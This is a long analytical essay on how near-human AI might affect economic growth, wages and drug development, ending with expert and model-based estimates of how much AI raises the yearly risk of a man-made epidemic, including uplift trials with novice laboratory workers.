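Few workers report having lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or similar advancement. The answers fit modest or gradual automation, but they leave out jobs that employers decided not to advertise. Workers may also not know whether AI caused a layoff.

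None of these results looks like sudden automation already under way. They are much weaker evidence about whether it is coming, because Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and nearly all the differences between them appear after 2027. An early sign of the extreme scenario would be employers laying off large numbers of experienced managers and professionals, since a hiring freeze alone can't shrink a workforce as fast as that scenario requires.

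## Would AI that stays near human level still transform the economy?

If AI stays near human level, it could produce two kinds of economy. In one, AI is a capable tool that people direct and check, and it changes work over decades. In the other, AI and robots do whole jobs as well as people, and companies can expand the workforce by building more machines. These economies would grow at very different rates, although forecasters often treat them as one scenario.

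### AI as a tool

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool and a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do it. Someone has to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and then organisations and laws have to change. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, adds that the early stages need feedback from the later ones, so a laboratory can't progress quickly by itself.

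Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI research to stall, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI will far outperform trained people with good tools. They accept chess as an exception, but predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than such people at forecasting elections, for example.

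They respond to the progress of 2026 by arguing that reliability has lagged behind ability. If an AI agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can hand those tasks over, but if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time, someone has to check everything. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

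Narayanan and Kapoor use software as their main test case because programmers adopted AI early and face few legal barriers. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for the result. Narayanan estimates that writing code was about a third of the work. If AI made that third instant and nothing else changed, a team could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects.

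This explanation depends on people continuing to make the decisions and answer for the results. Narayanan and Kapoor see that partly as a choice, which liability laws and professional standards can enforce. That makes it a less secure limit than a technical one, because some companies or countries may choose differently.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, while AI continued to improve quickly. They are starting a research organisation whose work will include testing whether AI can automate AI research. Narayanan had said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps through AI improving itself. He also thinks AI could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if the models stopped improving now.

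Acemoglu's estimate is far lower, at about 0.7% extra output over ten years. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates tend to consider only what recent models can do. Scaling Acemoglu's result up from 4.6% of tasks to every task, with the same saving on each, gives a gain of about 15%, or less than 0.4 percentage points a year over 40 years.

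Narayanan compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, so he presumably expects more than that. But even a doubling of output would add less than two percentage points a year to growth if it were spread over 40 years, the time factories took to reorganise around electricity. People could become much richer within a working lifetime without explosive growth.

### AI as a worker

The economist Robin Hanson studied the other kind of plateau in a 2001 paper on growth with machine intelligence. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) builds on his observation that rising wages encourage firms to automate, even when that means building machines that can do every job. If such machines can be built at a fixed price, however high, wages will eventually rise enough to make them worth building.

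In Trammell and Korinek's version, if capital earns a third of income, artificial workers become worth building once capital per worker reaches half the cost of one artificial worker. If each costs $2 million, that threshold is $1 million. Capital per worker that starts at $300,000 and grows by 2% a year will reach it in about 61 years. At that point, $2 million spent on an artificial worker earns as much as $2 million spent on ordinary equipment, even though the machines' price and abilities haven't changed. If each cost $600,000 instead, they would be worth building immediately.

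Artificial workers matter for growth because they remove the economy's dependence on the number of people. Today, if firms doubled their equipment without hiring anyone, output would rise by only about 26%, because there would be too few people to use it. If the new equipment included its own workers, output could double too. Firms could then reinvest part of the extra output in more machines and repeat the process. The calculation is:

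growth of capital = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Once machines do nearly all the work, output grows at about the same rate as capital. That rate depends on how much output is saved, on the *yield* (output per unit of capital), and on depreciation, the share of existing capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If capital is worth three years of output, for example, the yield is a third. With 25% of output saved and 5% depreciation, capital grows by 3.3% a year at a yield of a third and by 20% at a yield of one.

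| Yield | Growth with 25% saved | Growth with 50% saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 65% |

Replacing every worker therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. At a yield of a third, the economy grows about as fast as economies often have, even without new technology or a larger population. If technology also improves, each machine produces more and growth accelerates. A yield that started at a third and rose by 5% a year would reach 1.4 after about 29 years, enough for 30% growth.

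Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would sharply raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. They find the effect of automating research alone much less certain. Using a typical estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that automated research would raise the long-run rate of technological progress from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

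Progress could still speed up for a while first, and that might produce the robots needed to automate everything else. Returns to research could also be much better than the estimate implies, as they have been in computing. If neither happens, an economy with brilliant AI scientists but no robots could eventually grow more slowly than one with ordinary robots in every workplace.

### What determines the yield?

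The yield depends on how much a machine produces relative to the cost of the machine and everything it needs. Suppose a robot, its chips and its share of the factory cost $300,000. If they produce $100,000 of goods a year after subtracting the cost of materials and power, the yield is about 33% a year. Running the equipment for three shifts a day instead of one could raise it to 100%. This wouldn't work if the factory already runs all night, or if the extra goods sold only at much lower prices.

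Cheaper robots would also raise the yield, but only by a limited amount. If the robot accounts for $100,000 of the $300,000 and becomes free, the yield rises from a third to a half. Any further rise has to come from cheaper buildings and power stations, or from getting more output from them.

Growth also depends on how long equipment lasts. If a fifth of the machines wear out or become obsolete each year, growth at a yield of one falls from 20% to 5%. This is a serious problem for an economy that relies on computer chips, because companies replace chips much more often than buildings.

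AI that works only on computers could multiply faster than the formula implies, at least for a while, because investors can move money into chips from the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI needed about as much computation as one estimate for the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million human-level workers. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months, and at this pace it could run a billion such workers in about five and a half years. But the amount of computation each worker would need is very uncertain, and these workers couldn't do physical jobs such as mining copper or repairing power lines.

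As machines multiply, each new one has less land and other natural resources to work with, which could reduce its yield. Trammell and Korinek, following Hanson, examine an economy in which resources receive a fixed 5% of income. If general technology improves by 1% a year, long-run growth is about 1.5% a year when capital earns a third of income, but 20% when machines have replaced workers and capital earns 95%.

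The economy might take a very long time to reach that rate. With the same saving and depreciation as before and a starting yield of a third, capital growth would take about 55 years to rise from 3.3% to 7.5%. A forecast of 20% growth soon after full automation therefore depends on machines already being very productive, or on technology improving much faster.

### Is explosive growth likely?

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reviews about a dozen objections to the idea that widespread automation could raise growth to 30% a year or more. It puts the chance of such growth by the end of the century at about even. This estimate is a judgement about the arguments, not the result of a model, and it covers AI both with and without abilities beyond human level.

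The main argument that AI near human level would transform the economy is that it could both replace workers and contribute to research. Because technology would then improve too, doubling the number of machines and AI workers would more than double output, and growth would accelerate. Epoch AI cautions that other limits, such as the quality of institutions, may also have kept growth at its present rate.

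Epoch AI estimates that developers could get from AI that starts to affect the economy to AI that can automate everything in less than 40 years, even if this takes about ten billion times more computation, the largest increase it considers plausible. This estimate counters the objection that automation will take a very long time because developers will need so much more computing power and data. If AI stays near human level for a long time, robots could matter more than computation, because AI can't automate physical work until they are cheap and reliable enough.

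Another objection is that people may not trust AI to work unsupervised. Epoch AI considers a case in which a quarter of tasks still need people for this reason. In the task model, automating the other three quarters can raise output at most 16-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and only fourfold if it is near zero. A 16-fold rise would mean growth of 32% a year if it took ten years, but about 7% if it took 40. Slow adoption combined with some tasks that still need people could therefore prevent explosive growth, even if neither could alone.

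Epoch AI finds physical limits less convincing because energy use could rise a thousandfold. But if the economy grew 20% a year without becoming more energy-efficient, energy use would rise that much in about 38 years. Resource limits could therefore end a boom during a plateau of several decades, even if they didn't prevent it from starting.

Regulation is one of the objections Epoch AI takes most seriously. Governments can restrict large training runs or reserve certain jobs for people. Epoch AI doubts that such rules would hold indefinitely, because countries would have so much to gain from automation, and because better algorithms would make AI cheaper to develop. But a delay of 20 or 30 years would be enough to turn a sudden boom into a gradual one.

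### Why might wages fall towards the cost of a machine?

If a machine can do exactly the same job as a person, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than the machine costs for the same amount of work. Suppose a $100,000 robot costs $30,000 a year in wear, interest, power and repairs. If it works three times as many hours as a full-time employee, one employee's work costs $10,000 a year. Someone who now earns $50,000 for that job would have to accept about a fifth of their pay or find different work.

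Wages wouldn't fall that far immediately. While robots are scarce, their owners can charge nearly as much as human workers earn, and the profits encourage investors to build more. High returns on machines also push up interest rates. If interest on the robot rose from 10% to 50%, the equivalent of one full-time worker would cost about $23,000.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants and find that wages could eventually rise or fall. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ even slightly, existing workers as a group gain from the larger economy, though workers in some occupations may lose. Existing workers' wages could rise rapidly if land and other resources are not in short supply.

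Better robots can still reduce wages by drawing investment away from the tools that people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, capital earns a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, and robots improve by 10% a year. Wages then fall unless the technology people use improves by more than 5% a year. Scarce land lowers wages further, because people have to share it with a growing number of machines.

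Rising wages wouldn't prevent extreme inequality either. Suppose output grows by 20% a year, wages grow by 5%, and the number of workers stays the same. After 20 years, wages are about 2.7 times as high, but workers' share of income has fallen from 60% to about 4%. Almost all the income goes to people who own machines or land.

People would keep some advantage wherever customers care who does the work. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. Trammell and Korinek also describe an unusual case in which machines can build more machines but can't easily replace people in making consumer goods and services. If capital grew by 20% a year and earned a third of the income from consumer goods, consumption would grow by about 6.7% a year and workers would earn the other two thirds. This holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in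 consumer production is exactly one, so it is more a possibility than a forecast.

### Which forecasts need superintelligence?

Most of the large economic effects that forecasters describe need cheap human-level labour, not superintelligence.

| Forecast | Superintelligence needed? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 0.7% gain over ten years | No | Modest adoption of tools like recent chatbots |
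| Mass unemployment among office workers | No | Fast adoption of AI that can do most cognitive work |
| Growth of about 20% a year, with a labour share near zero | No | AI and robots that can do nearly every job, with a yield of about one |
| Growth of 30% a year or more | No | The same machines with a higher yield, or much more saving |
| Davidson and colleagues' growth without limit within six years | Not necessarily | Automated research that keeps making AI workers cheaper and more numerous |
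| Centuries' worth of inventions within months | Yes, or something very close to it | AI research far beyond human ability, with few physical delays |

Davidson and colleagues' forecast is a borderline case because their model counts AI workers without requiring any of them to be smarter than a person. AI could stay at human level while each copy became much cheaper to run. But if a plateau also stopped progress in software and chips, the feedback loop in their model would stop too.

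Superintelligence would matter most for timing. It might design cheap robots in a few months, while human-level researchers could need decades. It might also find ways to raise the yield that would never occur to people. But someone would still have to build the first factories, and each generation of machines would have to produce the next.

Current data show little sign of such a boom. Trammell and Korinek report that tests by the economist William Nordhaus, updated to 2025, found no acceleration in growth and no surge in information technology's share of capital. The supply chains for robots and computers also showed little evidence that machines were starting to drive growth on their own. An economy heading for 20% growth through cheap artificial workers should show these changes early, because it has to build the machines first.

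## How much could AI speed up biology and medicine?

Even in a fast takeoff, biology would be hard to speed up because so much of the work involves waiting. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, and animal experiments can take months. To find out whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to give it to healthy people and see how many become ill, which takes years however clever the researchers are.

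In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggests thinking about this in terms of *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. Greater intelligence helps little while a laboratory is waiting for its cells to grow. It also can't make up for missing data, and biologists are short of clean data because thousands of processes in the body affect one another. Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Later, AI might find ways around some of them, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces an experiment on animals.

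### Benjamin Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones quantifies this idea. He treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, just as he, Aghion and Charles Jones treated the economy in their 2019 paper on AI and growth. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

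An earlier study that he co-wrote covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In the median field, bottlenecks were about as strong as an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 implies. The study compared teams made up of different people, not different machines, so it is only a rough guide to AI. At that elasticity, if some tasks became infinitely productive, progress could speed up by at most

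1 / (share of research spending that goes to all other tasks)²

Equipment, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending, and labour for the rest. If these non-labour inputs became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do this for only half of them, leaving centrifuges and buildings as they are, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now:

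| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up with infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, progress can't become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of people's research tasks, however intelligent it is. If AI takes over 80% of them, a tenfold speedup requires machines to become only about ten times as productive as they are now. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one important task far faster without doing much to speed up drug development as a whole. Benjamin Jones thinks superintelligence could multiply progress in pure mathematics or software, but might speed up drug development only modestly because experiments make up so much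 of the work.

His model measures progress per dollar, so it leaves out delays that more money can't shorten. A company with a bigger budget can run more experiments, but it still has to wait a year to find out whether a drug works for that long.

### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose a new drug takes four years of design and laboratory work, followed by six years of trials in people. If AI cuts the first part by 90%, the whole process takes 6.4 years instead of ten, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the drug would still take six years.

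Trials often take longer than that. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the industry's median clinical development time in 2025 at ten years. With ten years of trials, the same saving in laboratory time shortens the programme from 14 years to 10.4, a speed-up of about 1.35 times.

Some companies have already made part of this saving. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the biotechnology company Insilico took 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate ready for preclinical development, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. Meanwhile, trials have become slower. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025,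 while patient enrolment time rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months.

AI could help with some of these delays. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between one trial and the next had grown by three months. Companies spend much of that time making decisions and preparing for the next trial, which AI can speed up more easily than the course of a disease.

### Better candidates or faster laboratories?

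Most drugs that enter trials fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 70% of drugs pass Phase I, which mainly tests safety in 20 to 100 people. About 33% of those pass Phase II, which tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Between 25% and 30% of the drugs that pass Phase II also pass Phase III, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 6% of drugs pass all three phases, or about one in 16.

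Choosing better candidates could therefore matter more than saving time. Suppose the industry starts 100 of the ten-year programmes every year and six succeed. Without improvement, patients get 60 new drugs in ten years and 120 in twenty.

| Improvement | Extra drugs within 10 years | Extra drugs within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work takes 90% less time | 22 | 22 |
| Success rate doubles | 0 | 60 |
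| Both | 43 | 103 |

Faster laboratory work increases the number of new drugs only temporarily, because the new programmes finish alongside the old ones for 3.6 years. Output then returns to six drugs a year. A higher success rate adds six drugs every year, but only after ten years, because the better candidates have to go through the whole programme first.

Faster laboratories could also start more programmes. But at today's success rates, ten times as many programmes would require about ten times as many trial patients, and companies already struggle to find enough.

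It is too early to tell whether AI improves drugs' success rates in clinical trials by much. Boston Consulting Group analyzed about two dozen AI-discovered molecules and found that 80% to 90% passed Phase I, compared with about half of drugs historically, according to ProMarket. Their Phase II success rate was about 40%, which the group considered ordinary. The data firm PitchBook, quoted in BioSpace, also found a Phase II success rate of 40% for AI drugs but compared it with an industry average of 29%, which makes it an improvement. PitchBook noted that companies focused on AI had completed only ten trials.

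Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I, a much higher share than for similar programmes without AI. In Phase II, the two groups had about the same results. However, the 75% Phase I rate is only slightly above the 70% the FDA gives for drugs in general.

A likely reason for the weaker Phase II results is that companies mostly use AI to design molecules for known biological targets. A better molecule may be safer, but it will still fail if the target has little to do with the disease. At the FDA's rates, raising Phase I success from 70% to 90% would produce 29% more successful drugs, while doubling Phase II success would produce twice as many. AI that helped scientists understand diseases better would therefore be more useful than AI that only designed better molecules.

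### AI-designed drugs in 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide on it by mid-March 2027. After 16 weeks, zasocitinib had completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for a rival pill.

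Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in what it calls the first Phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Other drugs discovered with AI have failed, including Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

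Investors expect much more from AI drug design. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug design company that grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, raised $5 billion. Its results so far are preclinical, and it has not yet tested a drug of its own in people.

### Can researchers avoid the wait?

Automated laboratories can run many experiments at the same time. Suppose an experiment needs one day of handling and six days for cells to grow. A robot that did the handling instantly would shorten the experiment only from seven days to six, but it might process a thousand dishes at once. Running more dishes helps a lot if the experiments are independent, but if each depends on the result of the last, ten rounds still take 60 days.

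AI could also reduce the number of rounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that with AI researchers so plentiful, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful experiments. If this reduced ten rounds to four, the work would take 24 days. They expect people to carry out many of the experiments at first, perhaps with AI managing them, and robots to take over later. Drug companies are still at an early stage of this change. Roland reports that most of their AI research deals in 2025 were for discovering drugs.

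Simulation could replace some experiments. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and potential drugs fit together. Better predictions could save chemists from making and testing many molecules that don't work. But predicting whether a molecule attaches to a protein is much easier than predicting how a patient will feel after taking it for a year. Simulating a whole patient would need data that biologists don't yet have.

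Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. As a rule, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. If patients joined at the same rate, a trial that would have taken 16 months to enrol them would take four. A larger effect doesn't make a slow disease progress faster, though, or make side effects that take several years to develop appear sooner.

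Changes in regulation could save time too. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and thinks they could have done it in about two. But COVID-19 was unusually favourable, because the virus was so common that a large trial could quickly compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. For most drugs, the regulator's final review is a small part of the total development time. Zasocitinib's review will take about six months, so instant approval would save little time compared with shorter trials.

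### Fifty to 100 years of biology in five to ten

Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He expected this to include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancers and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

Amodei's argument starts from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that give biologists new ways to measure or change living things. He guesses that about one arrives each year and that they account for more than half of progress in biology. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Since many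 such discoveries don't depend on one another, Amodei thinks a large number of brilliant AI researchers could make them at least ten times as fast.

CRISPR's success is obvious in hindsight, but a researcher in the 1980s would have had to pick it out from countless other oddities in bacteria. Overall progress also depends on the rest of biology. If discoveries like CRISPR account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while everything else continues at its old pace, total progress is only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei responds that most of the rest follows from the discoveries.

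Dario Amodei doubts that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and too many would have to work the first time. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gives more weight than he does to human imperfections and legal and institutional obstacles.

Amodei's forecast can't be tested directly yet, because the five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Today's AI meets part of the definition. It has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve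 for decades, but it still does poorly at open-ended research. The lack of an approved AI drug in 2026 is therefore little evidence against his forecast.

His assumption about trials is easier to check. He expects highly effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish, but the current median for clinical development alone is ten years. At that pace, a drug invented after powerful AI arrived would not reach patients within his five to ten years. His forecast could still come true for biological knowledge, but the cures he lists require trials to become several times faster, and so far they have become slower. An increase in lifespan would be especially hard to confirm, because without reliable early signs of slower ageing, researchers would have to wait decades for the result.

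### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress, across all fields, within a decade of matching human researchers. They use the standard research equation, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, to estimate how much research effort this would take. For progress to be ten times as fast, effort would first have to jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40% a year for ten years, a total increase of about 600-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold.

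Despite this enormous surplus, the forecast depends much more on how much of the physical work AI can take over than on whether research effort grows a thousandfold or a trillionfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold because physical work and experiments could hold research back. But in one of their calculations, thinking and physical resources have an elasticity of substitution of one, so more thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. At Benjamin Jones's elasticity of 0.5, it can't. If thinking accounts for 70% of research spending and becomes infinitely productive, progress is at most 11 times as fast. If half of that 70% is hands-on laboratory work that AI can't do, the limit falls to 2.4 times.

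MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in computing or mathematics could make up for slow progress in medicine. Benjamin Jones thinks slow fields will hold back the average, and health is one of his examples. Someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so a large increase in lifespan requires progress against many diseases at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less explosive progress in drug development too, so they could be right about technology in general even if medicine advanced much more slowly.

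### Ten years of medicine on each path

In a fast takeoff, AI might design thousands of promising drugs within a year or two. If trials still took six years, the first drugs would reach patients around year seven or eight, and there would be too few hospitals and volunteers to test most of the others. Drugs that worked extremely well could arrive much sooner, perhaps in year three, and Amodei's list of cures would begin to look achievable within a decade only if that happened. Trials would not delay anyone who used the same knowledge to make a biological weapon.

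A gradual takeoff would give hospitals, drug companies and regulators time to adapt. They could compare each generation of simulations with real trial results and drop experiments that were no longer needed. But most new drugs reaching patients in the first ten years would come from the AI of the first few years, so the largest benefits would probably arrive in the second decade.

If AI levelled off near human ability, the results would depend heavily on robots. If it did mainly desk work, the 22 extra drugs in the example, an increase of about a third over ten years, would be a reasonable guide. If it could also run laboratories cheaply, it might do more for medicine than a superintelligence that couldn't. In Benjamin Jones's model, machines that take over 80% of people's research tasks and become ten times as productive speed up progress almost tenfold. Infinitely productive machines that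 take over only a quarter of those tasks speed it up fourfold.

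## How much do near-human systems raise the risk of a man-made epidemic?

AI could make a man-made epidemic more likely by helping more people do what trained biologists can already do, and by helping trained biologists do things that nobody can do yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, calls the first effect lowering barriers and the second raising the ceiling.

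An AI near human level can guide a beginner through work that specialists already do. It needs to know about as much as a good specialist, and being far more capable would add little. The size of this effect then depends mostly on how many people have access to the AI and how many of them want to cause harm. The second effect, extending what experts can do, keeps growing with capability because every gain in research ability could lead to something new. It can begin before superintelligence, since specialised design tools already help experts.

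AI companies divide the risk in a similar way. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

### What do experts think the yearly risk is?

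The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI reached a particular capability by early 2026.

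The median expert put the annual risk of a man-made epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing problems with laboratory experiments. The superforecasters started from a similar figure, 0.38%, but raised it only to 0.7%. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.3% gives a total risk of about 3%, and 1.5% gives about 14%.

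OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey, though most participants had expected AI to take until after 2030. By then, AI probably also performed strongly on long written questions about biological threats, which was a second condition.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% a year now. People who expected this test result in the 2030s may have pictured an AI that was also much better than o3 at everything else. They may also have assumed that an AI with such a high score would greatly help a beginner in a laboratory, which later evidence calls into question.

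If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two sets of precautions. AI companies would have to keep the weights of their leading models private and protect the models against misuse, and major economies would have to require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. Together, these precautions would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. But some developers still publish the weights of capable models, so the 0.4% estimate assumes stronger protections than exist today.

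### From test results to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models a narrower danger for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He breaks the risk into six estimates:

1. How many people have the education and resources to be relevant.
2. What share of them could make a virus in a laboratory.
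3. What share the authorities or other defences would stop.
4. What share would try in a given year.
5. How likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic (about 20%).
6. How many people the epidemic would kill (about 2.5 million).

Righetti based these figures on past bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. He then changed some of them to represent AI that met two conditions. A randomised trial would have to show that the AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts would have to judge that it helped people produce satisfactory attack plans.

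If AI met both conditions and nobody added safeguards, the number of people who could engineer a virus would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. The risk rises by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because he assumes that people with less training are less likely to try.

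If one attack in five grows into an epidemic, these figures imply roughly one attack every 130 years without AI and one every 19 years with it.

These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the ranges overlap. His range for expected deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000. The figure of 14,000 is the median of his simulations, and the average is probably much higher because a few simulations produce very large death tolls.

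Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

All these estimates mainly cover the first effect. When Righetti assumed AI could also help attackers identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, his estimate rose from 14,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year. Part of that increase comes from the second effect, and part from AI spreading sensitive information that some experts already have.

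| | Forecasting Research Institute | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people | An epidemic started by one attacker or a very small group |
| Yearly risk without the AI capability | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Yearly risk with it | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Capability | AI matches the best team of virologists on a test | AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and helps with planning |
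| Has AI reached it? | Yes, by April 2025 | Not demonstrated |

The two studies agree that AI could multiply the risk by about five to seven. They aren't fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run the survey that Righetti used. Both also rely on people's judgement about a kind of attack with almost no precedent.

### Do people with AI do better in the laboratory?

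Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person can do with AI than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The first trials measured uplift on written tasks. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, either with Claude Opus 4 or with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, and the Claude group scored 2.53 times as high.

Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant extra risk. This threshold was strange, because a group that started at 25% could improve only fourfold if the top score was 100%. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model would give beginners dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards. Meta found no significant uplift in a planning trial of its older Llama 3 model.

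Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more realistic trial by the research organisation Active Site. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against misuse turned off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

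Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, Hong and colleagues would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

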